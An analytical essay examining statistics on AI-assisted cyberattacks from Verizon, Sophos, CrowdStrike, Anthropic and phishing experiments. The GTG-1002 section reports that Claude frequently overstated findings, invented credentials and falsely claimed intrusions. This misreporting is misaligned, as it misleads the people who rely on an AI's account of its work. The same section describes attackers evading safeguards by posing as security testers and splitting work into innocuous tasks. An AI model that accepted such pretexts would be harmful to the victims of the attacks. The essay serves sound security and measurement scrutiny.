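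Reuters covered the release the same day in Shepardson's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026), which opened by stating that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had surpassed stolen credentials. This phrase very likely merged the two halves of the press release's sentence. An AI-detected vulnerability would be a flaw found using AI, but Verizon's breach data doesn't record how flaws were found. The headline broadened the claim further to "AI-related data breaches". The next day, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN used the same wording in *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026).

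A rewritten version of the Reuters story was better. Shepardson, in *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says*, gives the 31 percent as the share of breaches that started with a software flaw, without calling them AI-related. But the headline still has "AI-related data breaches", now described as "surging". Showing a surge would require counts of such breaches from at least two years, and Verizon had published none.

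Security outlets made the claim more definite. Hackread claimed in the headline of its *Verizon DBIR* article that AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities "in 31% of Recent Breaches". Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, used Hackread as its source for *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). The full title applies "AI Assisted" to 31 percent of breaches, but the text says only that 31 percent involved software flaws. Within three days, a security outlet and a government agency had presented the share of breaches that began with a flaw as the share in which AI helped.

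Reuters also took from the press release the claim that AI has cut the time defenders have to respond "from months to mere hours". The report's main vulnerability analysis mostly measures how long defenders take, in days and weeks, and doesn't compare how quickly attackers work with and without AI.

CPO Magazine's account fits the evidence in the report much better than the mistaken coverage does. It said the researchers attributed the rise more to trouble with patching than to AI.

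### Other explanations for the rise

Verizon measured patching using the US agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations fully fixed 26 percent of the catalogued flaws found on their systems in 2025, down from 38 percent in 2024. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11.

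That could produce more break-ins through software flaws even if attackers changed nothing. In one very large dataset, defenders fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed them, 30 percent more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share they fixed this early fell from 17 to 12 percent.

AI could have added to the extra workload by helping people find flaws, but the age of the flaws suggests that this wasn't the main cause in 2025. Nearly half of the catalogued flaws with detectable attacks were attacked almost every day, and 80 percent of those were already public before 2024. Attackers didn't need a chatbot to discover these older flaws, though they might have used one to write code for exploiting them.

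The way Verizon collects data may matter as much as patching. The number of breaches in the 2026 edition grew significantly, which Verizon attributes partly to new contributors. It also collected cases in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware gangs. Such campaigns often rely on a single flaw. In 2025, the Clop gang used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software to compromise more than 100 organisations, each of which counts as a separate breach in a breach database.

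An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a database holds 1,000 breaches, and 200 of them (20 percent) began with a software flaw. The next year's data is the same, except that the researchers add 160 victims of one mass campaign that exploited a flaw. Now 360 of 1,160 breaches (31 percent) began with a flaw. Verizon's dataset is far larger and drew on many campaigns, so this isn't necessarily what happened there. But one successful gang and better data on its victims can produce the same jump from 20 to 31 percent.

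Bulk collection can also include breaches that never happened. Verizon checked the victims that ransomware gangs announced against payments into the gangs' cryptocurrency wallets. For the median gang, only about 9 percent of announced victims had paid, compared with 31 percent of victims in Verizon's other ransomware data. Verizon suspects that gangs invent some victims and recycle others from old breaches. But victims who pay quickly may never appear on a gang's list, which would lower the 9 percent figure even if every listed breach were real.

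Verizon acknowledges most of these problems. In an appendix, it calls the data a sample of convenience and warns that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to be included. Its margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points, covers only random error. In another appendix, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue explains that a breach can appear in the data only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, the record is detailed enough, and a contributor has that record. Like the victim surveys, this data leaves out failed attacks, so it can't be used to calculate an attack success rate.

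### Sophos found the opposite trend

The security company Sophos reports in *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) that exploited software flaws caused 18 percent of ransomware attacks, down from 32 percent a year earlier. Flaws had been the leading cause for three years, but malicious emails (26 percent) and phishing (24 percent) became the top two causes. Another well-known source, published within a few months of this one, reported that flaws had risen to first place.

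The 14-point drop is far too big to be due to chance, since even the smaller Sophos sample has a random error of less than two points. The two sources measure different things.

| | Verizon | Sophos |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Organisations with a confirmed data breach of any kind | Organisations hit by ransomware, even if they stopped it in time |
| Size | Any, but unknown for two thirds of breaches | 100 to 5,000 employees |
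| Period | November 2024 to October 2025 | The 12 months before a survey in January to March 2026 |
| Who reports the cause | Investigators, police, insurers, public records | The victim's IT and security staff |
| What "cause" means | First known step of the breach | The one root cause the respondent picked |
| Share starting with a flaw | 20%, then 31% | 32%, then 18% |

Verizon and Sophos could report opposite trends simply because they cover different sets of attacks. Ransomware played a part in about half of Verizon's breaches. Suppose the share involving exploited flaws fell from 32 to 18 percent in that half, as Sophos found, and rose from 8 to 44 percent in the other half. The overall share would then rise from 20 to 31 percent, as Verizon reports. The increase assumed for the other half is implausibly large, but mass data theft through a single flaw would push in that direction.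 Sophos's survey would capture little of that theft, because only 2 percent of the attacks in it involved extortion without encryption.

Verizon's published breakdown can't confirm or exclude this. Of the breaches it calls "System Intrusion", 77 percent involved ransomware and 39 percent involved an exploited flaw at some point. At least 16 percent must therefore have involved both, so flaws played a part in at least a fifth of the ransomware cases, though the true share could be much higher. Nobody can rerun the comparison on companies of the size Sophos surveys, because Verizon doesn't know the size of most victims.

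The periods also differ. They overlap for most of 2025, but the Sophos answers run into early 2026 and don't cover the last weeks of 2024. One big campaign in a month that only one source covers could change that source's result.

The recorded cause of a breach also depends on who names it. If an employee types a password into a fake login page and the attacker uses it a week later, one respondent will call that phishing and another will call it compromised credentials, and both are right. An investigator with the logs may do better than someone recalling the attack for a survey. However, Sophos has kept its mix of company sizes steady for seven years, while Verizon's contributors change. The Sophos figure is probably the better guide to trends among mid-sized ransomware victims, though respondents may not know the cause. For breaches in general, Verizon has far more cases and better informed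 sources, but it's harder to tell how much of the change in its figures comes from actual changes in breaches and how much from changes in data collection.

People could attribute a rise in software flaws to AI finding them, or a rise in malicious email to AI writing it. Since AI could explain either trend, neither is evidence that AI is helping attackers unless someone predicts in advance which one AI should produce. Sophos's own data shows flaws going down, but the company warns that AI's skill at finding vulnerabilities could push them back up in the year ahead, a prediction that its next survey can test.

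### CrowdStrike's 89 percent

CrowdStrike uses a third kind of data, telemetry from its customers' machines, and its analysts try to identify the group behind each attack. According to its 2026 threat report, as Shepardson quotes it, "AI-enabled adversaries increased attacks by 89% year-over-year".

Unlike the 31 percent, CrowdStrike's figure is a claim about AI. But its wording links AI to the adversary rather than to the attack, so the count may include attacks in which the group used no AI, as in the withdrawn MIT Sloan paper. CrowdStrike has much better evidence about attackers than that paper did, and may well have good grounds for each label.

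A count of attacks by groups known to use AI can grow because analysts add groups to the list, as well as because the groups attack more. For example, analysts might know of ten groups that use AI, each making ten attacks a year. The following year, they catch nine other established groups using a chatbot. All 19 groups make ten attacks each, as they always have, but the count rises from 100 to 190, or 90 percent. If the analysts applied the new list to both years, the rise would be zero. Analysts are quite likely to find more AI users in a period when almost everyone is starting to use AI and security companies have started looking for it.

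A security company also sees more attacks when it protects more computers. If CrowdStrike's customers had grown by 20 percent (an invented figure), an 89 percent rise in attacks would be a rise of about 58 percent per customer. New customers may also differ from old ones. A company that signs up hospitals or government departments for the first time will start seeing the groups that target them.

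Telemetry also misses some attacks. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found in its 2025 casework that sophisticated spies avoided detection by using unmonitored network equipment and functions already built into the victim's systems. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) contrasts these spies with criminal groups that seek immediate impact. Endpoint software, which runs on laptops and servers, probably detects the criminals more reliably. If AI mostly helped attackers avoid detection, this kind of data could show fewer attacks while the problem got worse.

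An 89 percent rise is also hard to interpret without knowing whether attacks by groups without the label rose as much. A smaller rise among those groups would be more suggestive, but it still wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. CrowdStrike also says that AI "elevated less sophisticated threat actors", but a count of attacks can't show that AI made attackers more capable.

### The 29-minute breakout time

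CrowdStrike also reports that the average breakout time fell to 29 minutes in 2025. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine they access to another on the same network. Intruders are much easier to deal with before they spread, and a security team that takes an hour to respond will usually be too late to prevent that.

It is weaker evidence about AI. CrowdStrike's earlier reports put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions at 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. The first of those drops was nearly complete when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and whatever was already making criminals faster could have continued to do so. AI may have contributed to the later drops, but nobody can tell how much from these averages.

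Verizon describes several ways intruders could get faster without AI. Criminals can buy access from brokers, who charge around $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. An intruder who starts with administrator rights can skip one of the slower steps. Attackers have also moved towards the legitimate remote management software that IT departments use. Its share of System Intrusion breaches rose by 240 percent in a year. These tools work straight away, and the victim's defences may already allow them. Gangs also get faster with practice, and ordinary scripts can run the same commands on every victim.

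The average breakout time can fall even if no intruder gets faster, because it covers only intruders who reach a second machine before defenders remove them. For example, if four intruders take 10, 20, 57 and 105 minutes to get there, their average is 48 minutes. If defenders improve and remove anyone still on the first machine after an hour, the slowest intruder drops out of the data and the average falls to 29 minutes. Those two averages match CrowdStrike's for 2024 and 2025, and in this example the entire drop comes from defenders improving.

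That probably doesn't explain all of the real fall. But it's a serious possibility for any company whose product is meant to stop intruders quickly, and the effect gets stronger as the product improves.

The measured time also depends on how early the company detects the attack. If an attacker enters through a device that doesn't run the company's software, the first visible sign may come later, on a laptop or server. More attacks of that kind would shorten the measured time without shortening the attack. Better detection of the first step would lengthen the measured time.

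### What these series could show

All three sources would be much more informative if their definitions stayed fixed, or if the publishers recalculated old years whenever they changed something. Verizon sometimes recalculates. Its 2025 edition gave a median ransom payment of $115,000 for 2024. Verizon then added contributors who negotiate and track payments, and with their data included, the 2024 median becomes $150,000. The 2026 edition gives a median of $139,875 for 2025, which is about 7 percent lower than the revised figure but more than a fifth higher than the original one.

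Changes in classification can also exaggerate shifts in what attackers target. The share of breaches involving network devices roughly tripled between the 2025 and 2026 editions of Verizon's report, from 1.5 percent to 5 percent under the current definition. The 2025 edition originally gave 0.3 percent, which would make the rise seventeenfold, but Verizon has since changed how it classifies remote access equipment.

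Verizon could check the 31 percent in a similar way, by recalculating the share using only contributors who supplied data in both years, and again with each mass campaign counted once, and publishing the results. If software flaws still overtook stolen credentials on both measures, that would be good evidence of a real shift in how attackers get in, though not that AI caused it. Companies could then sensibly move money from password security to patching.

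The equivalent for CrowdStrike would be to report attacks per customer, counting only customers present in both years and using the same list of AI-using groups for each year. CrowdStrike could also replace the average breakout time with the share of all intruders who reached a second machine within 30 minutes, which would keep the intruders whom defenders stopped in the denominator. In the example with four intruders, that share is 50 percent in both years, which correctly shows that nobody got faster.

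Measures like these would show whether attackers were entering by different routes, attacking each customer more often or moving faster once inside. The timing of any change would then provide a little evidence about AI's role. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Verizon's current data end in October 2025, but the 2027 edition should cover the year to October 2026. If AI is making flaws much easier to exploit, the share of breaches that exploit them should rise again in that edition, most steeply for flaws that became public after spring 2026.

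## What Anthropic's misuse reports reveal

Unlike the companies that collect breach data, Anthropic can see directly when attackers use its Claude models. Its threat intelligence team investigates misuse, bans the accounts responsible and publishes some of its findings. Two of its publications give figures on how attackers use AI. One describes a single espionage campaign, and the other analyses 832 banned accounts.

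### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

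The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, a product that lets the model write and run code by itself. A human operator entered a target, and the framework split the job into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude. These copies ran ordinary open-source hacking tools to map the target's systems and look for flaws. When they got into a system, they collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by how valuable it looked. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests, and few of the tasks looked malicious on their own.

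Humans still approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in and choosing which data to take. In a blog post announcing the report, Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign needed perhaps four to six of these decisions.

Claude was also unreliable. According to Anthropic, it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would report that it had got into an internal system when it hadn't (*Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks*, 2025). The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time that automation saved.

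### How Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90 percent

The most quoted number from the campaign is Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic inferred this from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not publish a count of tasks or explain how it turned these signals into a percentage.

It is also unclear what the percentage is a share of. The report applies it to "tactical work" and puts the human part at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, described the share in two other ways in testimony to Congress in December 2025. He told members that the attackers automated 80 to 90 percent of the work "that previously required humans to do", according to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The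 Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In his written statement, the figure is a share of the campaign's tasks.

The share of tasks Claude does can be very different from the share of human work it replaces. If Claude ran 900 scans and a human made 100 decisions, Claude did 90 percent of the tasks. But ordinary software has run scans unattended for decades, so most of those scans would not have required a human anyway.

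Measured by time, the human share in the report's two worked examples is somewhere between 1 and 14 percent, a lower range than 10 to 20 percent. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spends five to twenty minutes.

None of this includes building the framework, which Klein called the hardest and most "human intensive" part in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. To use invented numbers, if the framework took 400 hours to build, and in one campaign Claude then ran for 300 hours and the operators worked for 20, humans would account for 58 percent of the hours. If the group reused the framework for ten such campaigns, the human share would drop to 17 percent.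 So an AI share of 80 to 90 percent could be about right for a group that attacks many targets but far too high for one that attacks a few.

Anthropic also treats the speed of the attack as proof that Claude was acting autonomously. It first claimed "thousands of requests per second" in its blog post, then corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Nobody types several commands a second, so even the corrected figure is good evidence of automation. But a simple password-guessing script can also work at that speed, so the pace alone doesn't show what a language model added.

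Klein and Graham both compared Claude's contribution to the work of about ten people. Graham called this a "preliminary estimate" and described a ten-person team managed by one human operator. In that picture Claude would make up ten of the eleven workers, or 91 percent, so the comparison may restate the 80 to 90 percent figure rather than add separate evidence. It is still the closest Anthropic comes to estimating uplift for this campaign, but it is a judgement by people who read the logs, and nobody measured how long a human team would have taken.

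### An attack success rate with nothing to compare it to

Public accounts of attacks rarely include the failures, but this one does, so readers can calculate a success rate. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that as many as four intrusions succeeded, which for 30 targets is a rate of at most about 13 percent. CyberScoop began its article by saying that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, which would make the rate 100 percent.

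Even if these 30 targets were a random sample of AI-run attacks, four successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 31 percent. They weren't a random sample, and there are other problems with the figure:

- It is a rate per organisation. Claude may have tried dozens of ways into each one, so the rate per attempt could be far lower.
- Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over ten days. If ten of the 30 attacks were still under way (an invented number), the rate among the finished ones would be 4 out of 20, or 20 percent.
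- Anthropic saw only what the group did with Claude. It found signs that the attackers handed their access to other teams, whose later work it couldn't follow.
- Claude's own reports of success were unreliable, so somebody had to check them. Anthropic says it validated the intrusions but doesn't explain how.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how the same group would have done without AI. The table compares the actual result with three invented alternatives.

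| | Targets | Breaches | Success rate | What AI would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With Claude (actual)** | about 30 | up to 4 | about 13% | |
| Without AI: ten skilled people | 30 | 4 | 13% | Less labour, same result |
| Without AI: ten very careful people | 30 | 8 | 27% | Less labour, fewer breaches |
| Without AI: one person | 3 | 1 | 33% | More targets and breaches, lower success rate |

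The published evidence is compatible with all three. Anthropic's emphasis on speed and scale suggests it believes something like the first or the last. In the last, AI quadruples the number of breaches even though the success rate falls by more than half, as in the newcomers example at the start of this reference. Distinguishing between them would require a comparison group of similar attackers going after similar targets without AI, and neither Anthropic nor anyone else has published data on one.

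Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind, but it describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated. A campaign by skilled state hackers who built their own framework can show that AI saves such people labour, but not what a beginner would achieve with the same model.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Many security researchers disliked the report. Kevin Beaumont, who had also attacked the withdrawn MIT Sloan paper, complained to his followers that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let defenders check whether the same attackers have been in their own systems. He added that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", CyberScoop reported. A security specialist who writes as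 djnn objected that outsiders could verify very little of the report. Another consultant called it "90% Flex 10% Value", according to the technology news site The Stack.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with the company. Graham repeated this under oath and said the recipients included other leading AI developers. That answers part of the complaint, since those organisations could look for the attackers, but it doesn't help anyone else check the report.

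There was less disagreement about the techniques than the tone of the debate suggests. Anthropic itself wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods. They claim instead that the coordination was new.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often humans had to step in, and where the model had made things up. These questions are more useful than a request for indicators of compromise, which wouldn't answer them. A log of tasks, showing how long each one took and whether it worked, would help a lot, and Anthropic could have removed the victims' names and the attack code before publishing it.

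Other critics questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic does have policy goals, and Graham used the campaign in his testimony to argue for keeping limits on chip exports to China. Meta also had an interest, since it released open models. Neither company's interests are evidence of whether the intrusions happened. They probably did, since Anthropic notified the affected organisations and the authorities, any of whom could have contradicted it, and it had little to gain from inventing a case in which its own safeguards failed. It is less clear how much of the result was due to AI.

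Several people also wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted Washington to notice. Graham's simpler explanation was that Claude was good at coding and working as an agent. If Saade is right, the group chose Claude partly to be noticed, so the campaign is a poor guide to how spies normally use AI.

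A month earlier, the security company Volexity had reported on another group with suspected links to China, and it did publish indicators. It had "a high degree of confidence" that the group used language models, based on the pace and variety of its campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions, according to The Stack. Volexity acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this. It had to infer the use of AI from the attacks, whereas Anthropic could observe the AI use directly but saw only part of the attacks. A joint investigation of one campaign would provide better evidence than either company's report.

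Anthropic has since shared more technical evidence. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators of compromise for several of the groups it describes.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

A single campaign can't show how attackers in general use AI, so a broader dataset could be more useful. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. They don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned in total, so readers can't tell whether the 832 are most of them or a small fraction.

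They also use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although one attacker can hold several accounts. GTG-1002 used many.

Anthropic summarized each account's activity. Guru and colleagues then identified the techniques in each summary and matched them to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. Each observation means that somebody used Claude for a technique, and that use could range from asking for code to running commands inside a victim's network.

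The accounts used Claude mainly for preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69 percent) used it to develop capabilities, which nearly always meant writing malicious software. Almost 65 percent used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network (lateral movement).

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

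| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to help with the request, an interface that can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm, as judged by automated classifiers and investigators |

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Someone who clearly wants to cause harm and gets working malware from Claude might score 30 for threat and 30 for vulnerability. If there is no known victim and impact scores 0, multiplying gives 0 and adding gives 60. The score of 60 is more useful to a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, because the company wants to act before there is a victim.

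The drawback of adding is that a high score doesn't mean an attack worked or was likely to. Guru and colleagues write that their scores measure how concerning a case is and "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues write that this suggests AI is helping attackers carry out "increasingly sophisticated cyber operations with greater ease". A shorter summary published the same day, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), is more careful in its text and calls the rise "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more of a threat. The rise is also consistent with other explanations.

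**Better detection.** Guru and colleagues concede that improved detection may have contributed to the rise. It could account for all of it. Suppose Claude has 1,000 malicious users in each half of the year, and 400 of them deserve a rating of medium or higher. In the first half, Anthropic catches 120 of those 400 and 240 of the other 600, so 33 percent of the accounts it catches rate medium or higher. In the second half, it gets better at spotting serious misuse and catches 300 of the 400, but still 240 of the 600. The share rises to 56 percent (300 of 540), even though the users haven't changed.

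Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, close to the midpoint of the study, and responded by improving its cyber classifiers and working on ways to spot autonomous attacks early. Classifiers also supply part of the impact score. Unless Guru and colleagues scored all the accounts with the same version, a change in the classifiers could have affected both which accounts entered the study and how many points they got.

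Anthropic may also have seen more of what attackers do because they changed how they use AI. Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations, and that they later moved to Claude Code. When an attacker copies code from a chatbot, Anthropic can see the request but not how the code is used. When the attacker has Claude Code run the commands, Anthropic can also see the activity inside the victim's network. An attacker who did the same things in both periods would therefore seem to have progressed from writing software to running live operations.

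The study found a small shift of this kind. Searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves, and capability development fell by 12 percent. But Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk among people who used only the chatbot, only the programming interface or only the coding tools, which is some evidence against an explanation based on choice of product.

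**More capable models.** The vulnerability part of the score depends on how much the model can help, so an account can earn more points for the same request when Anthropic releases a stronger model. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would be enough to raise the share from 33 to 56 percent. This distribution is an assumption, since the study gives an average of 46.8 but no spread.

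In a sense, that would be a real increase in danger, because attackers can do more harm with a stronger model. But if a model's ability to help attackers raises the score, it would be circular to use a higher score as evidence that attackers achieved more with its help.

**The mix of users may have changed.** Skilled attackers may have started using Claude later than amateurs did. The share of accounts rated medium or higher would then rise even if Claude improved no one's skills. It would also rise if low-risk users left. In the first half, about 33 of every 100 accounts rated medium or higher and 67 rated low. If the users of 41 low-rated accounts gave up or moved to another model, 33 of the remaining 59 accounts, or 56 percent, would rate medium or higher.

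Guru and colleagues report seeing more low- and mid-skilled attackers using Claude for live operations, which would count against this explanation, but they give no numbers. The skill ratings are also flawed because Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools. When Claude Code chooses and runs the tools, some of the skill being graded is the model's. Guru and colleagues found that leaving out the skill grade barely changed the ranking of accounts, but they don't report whether the rise from 33 to 56 percent still appears without it.

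**Well-documented accounts.** An attacker who breaks into a real network leaves investigators a lot to document, while someone who asks for two scripts and disappears may not leave enough to be included in the study. If Anthropic's investigators spent more time on serious cases in the second half, the selected accounts would look riskier even if the banned accounts as a whole didn't. The summaries don't seem to have become more detailed, since the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves.

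That stability is slightly at odds with Anthropic's interpretation. Guru and colleagues write that the most common techniques, and how often attackers used them, changed little over the year. They attribute the growth in risk to activities such as lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and planting hidden access on web servers. If both halves of the year had the same number of accounts, the rise amounts to about 94 extra accounts rated medium or higher. Even if all 54 accounts that used lateral movement were in the second half, they could explain only slightly more than half of the rise. The other activities might explain the rest. A breakdown of the risk score by component and period would show whether attackers' behaviour or something else caused the rise.

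A stable list of techniques could still hide a real change in how attackers work. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than some accounts rated low risk. It was unusual because Claude linked the steps together and ran them with little supervision, and ATT&CK has no entry for that. This is a good reason to extend the catalogue, as Anthropic has proposed to MITRE. For now, Anthropic's technique counts can't measure the change it considers most important.

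The study has the same problem with skill. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, which Anthropic takes as a sign that AI can now do highly technical work for people who lack the knowledge. That may be true, but there is no matching figure for attackers without AI, and using Claude for a technique isn't the same as carrying it out successfully. Anthropic also says the study shows that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the rise from 33 to 56 percent is a change in a share, which could happen even if the number had fallen.

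### The same accounts in Verizon's report

Verizon published an earlier version of this analysis in its 2026 breach report, using 793 accounts. The totals differ mainly because Guru and colleagues, by their account, gave Verizon 11 months of data and later extended it to 12. If nothing else changed, the last month added only 39 accounts, compared with an average of 72 a month before that. The count depends on how many accounts Anthropic had caught, investigated and written up by a certain date, so the drop is not good evidence that attackers were losing interest in Claude.

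Verizon's and Anthropic's publications leave very different impressions. In Verizon's version, phishing made up 44 percent of the techniques for getting in, and theCUBE Research notes that fewer than 2.5 percent of observations involved less common techniques with few existing malware examples. This low share supports Verizon's judgement that AI mainly scales familiar techniques. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote in its summary that attackers were using AI in ways that make them more dangerous.

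Both conclusions could be right, since attackers can become more dangerous by using familiar techniques faster. But Verizon's conclusion follows fairly directly from a count of techniques, while Anthropic's relies on a risk score with several components.

### Later cases, and what OpenAI and Google found

Anthropic's September 2026 report returns to individual cases and gives more detail about what happened to the victims. One group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic describes successful data theft or access at three of them, or about 6 percent if there were no others. In another operation, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

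Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases support this less than they first seem to. Two of the Chinese-speaking operators were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. A Russian espionage group in the same report matches one that other researchers have tracked as Midnight Blizzard, so its members were hardly beginners. The best supporting case is a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude to develop a new way into websites and broke into at least four, though nobody knows what that person could have done without it.

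Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. A few are impressive, and a collection like this can prove that something is possible, but it can't show how common such cases are. In the report, Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, but it relies on the investigators' judgement of what the attackers would have managed without AI.

OpenAI's October 2025 report was more modest. It matched attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK and described, among other things, people using the company's models to build basic software for controlling infected machines. OpenAI rated this software "low-to-mid maturity malware", according to The Stack.

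Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that government-backed hackers had until recently used AI mainly for everyday jobs such as research and fixing code. Over the previous year, Google had found malicious programs that, while running, call a language model to write new code or disguise themselves. Hansen called these programs "still nascent". Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* describes GTG-1002 as a different and much more sophisticated use of AI.

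The three companies' findings don't contradict each other, but they can't be added up or ranked. Each company sees only its own customers, chooses its own cases and decides what counts as serious. Google has an advantage because its staff also investigate break-ins and can examine malicious programs found on victims' machines. OpenAI's models reportedly helped with basic tools, while Claude reportedly ran most of an espionage campaign. That difference might reflect the models, the attackers who chose them, or how hard each company looked.

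### What AI developers can't see

How much a developer can see of what happens to the victim depends on how the attacker uses the model. When the attacker uses an AI agent, the developer can see a lot, because responses from the victim's systems pass back through the model. This is probably why Anthropic could count GTG-1002's intrusions. When the attacker uses a chatbot, the developer usually sees nothing after the attacker copies the answer. Even with an agent, the developer may not learn whether the victim soon removed the intruder, what the stolen data was worth or whether anyone paid a ransom.

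Account data can also identify the wrong person. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen paying customers' access keys and run attacks at those customers' expense. One attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, and an activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Their requests initially looked to Anthropic like the customers' own traffic. Careful attackers who hide this way are less likely to appear among banned accounts than careless ones who sign up themselves, so studies of those accounts would make attackers look less skilled than they are.

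Attackers who run open models don't show up in this data. The Wall Street Journal reports that hackers often prefer such models because they are free and users can remove the restrictions. Criminals have since built attack tools on them. This makes even a simple trend in banned accounts hard to interpret. If stricter safeguards pushed half of Claude's malicious users to open models, Anthropic would have half as many accounts to ban, but just as many people would be using AI in attacks.

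## Experiments with AI-written phishing messages

Phishing is one of the few attacks whose success rate researchers can measure directly. They send harmless phishing emails to volunteers, or to an employer's staff as part of security training, and record who clicks on the link. This lets them count the failed attempts, which victims and AI developers rarely see, as well as the successful ones.

### The 2024 experiment

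In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues describe the most widely quoted of these tests. Spear phishing uses messages tailored to the target. The researchers recruited 101 people through campus flyers and university mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. They were not told that the emails would be phishing or that the researchers would track clicks. The researchers used a spreadsheet function to assign them randomly to four groups of about 25.

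| Group | Message | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A spam email from the researchers' own inboxes, adapted slightly | 12% |
| Human expert | One email by phishing experts, identical for the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person, based on the AI's own web research | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, but a person could correct the research or the text | 56% |

No whole number of people is 54 percent of 25, so the real count in the AI group was probably 14 of 26 or 13 of 24. With 14 of 26, the uncertainty works out as follows:

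standard error = √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 26) ≈ 9.8 percentage points

95 percent interval = 54 ± (1.96 × 9.8) ≈ 35 to 73 percent

That interval is wide, but it's enough to show that the AI emails did better than the control email, whose interval runs from about 4 to 30 percent. The groups were too small to show that AI matched the human experts. The difference between the two has a margin of error of about 27 points either way, so one could have been far better than the other. Reliably detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 390 people per group.

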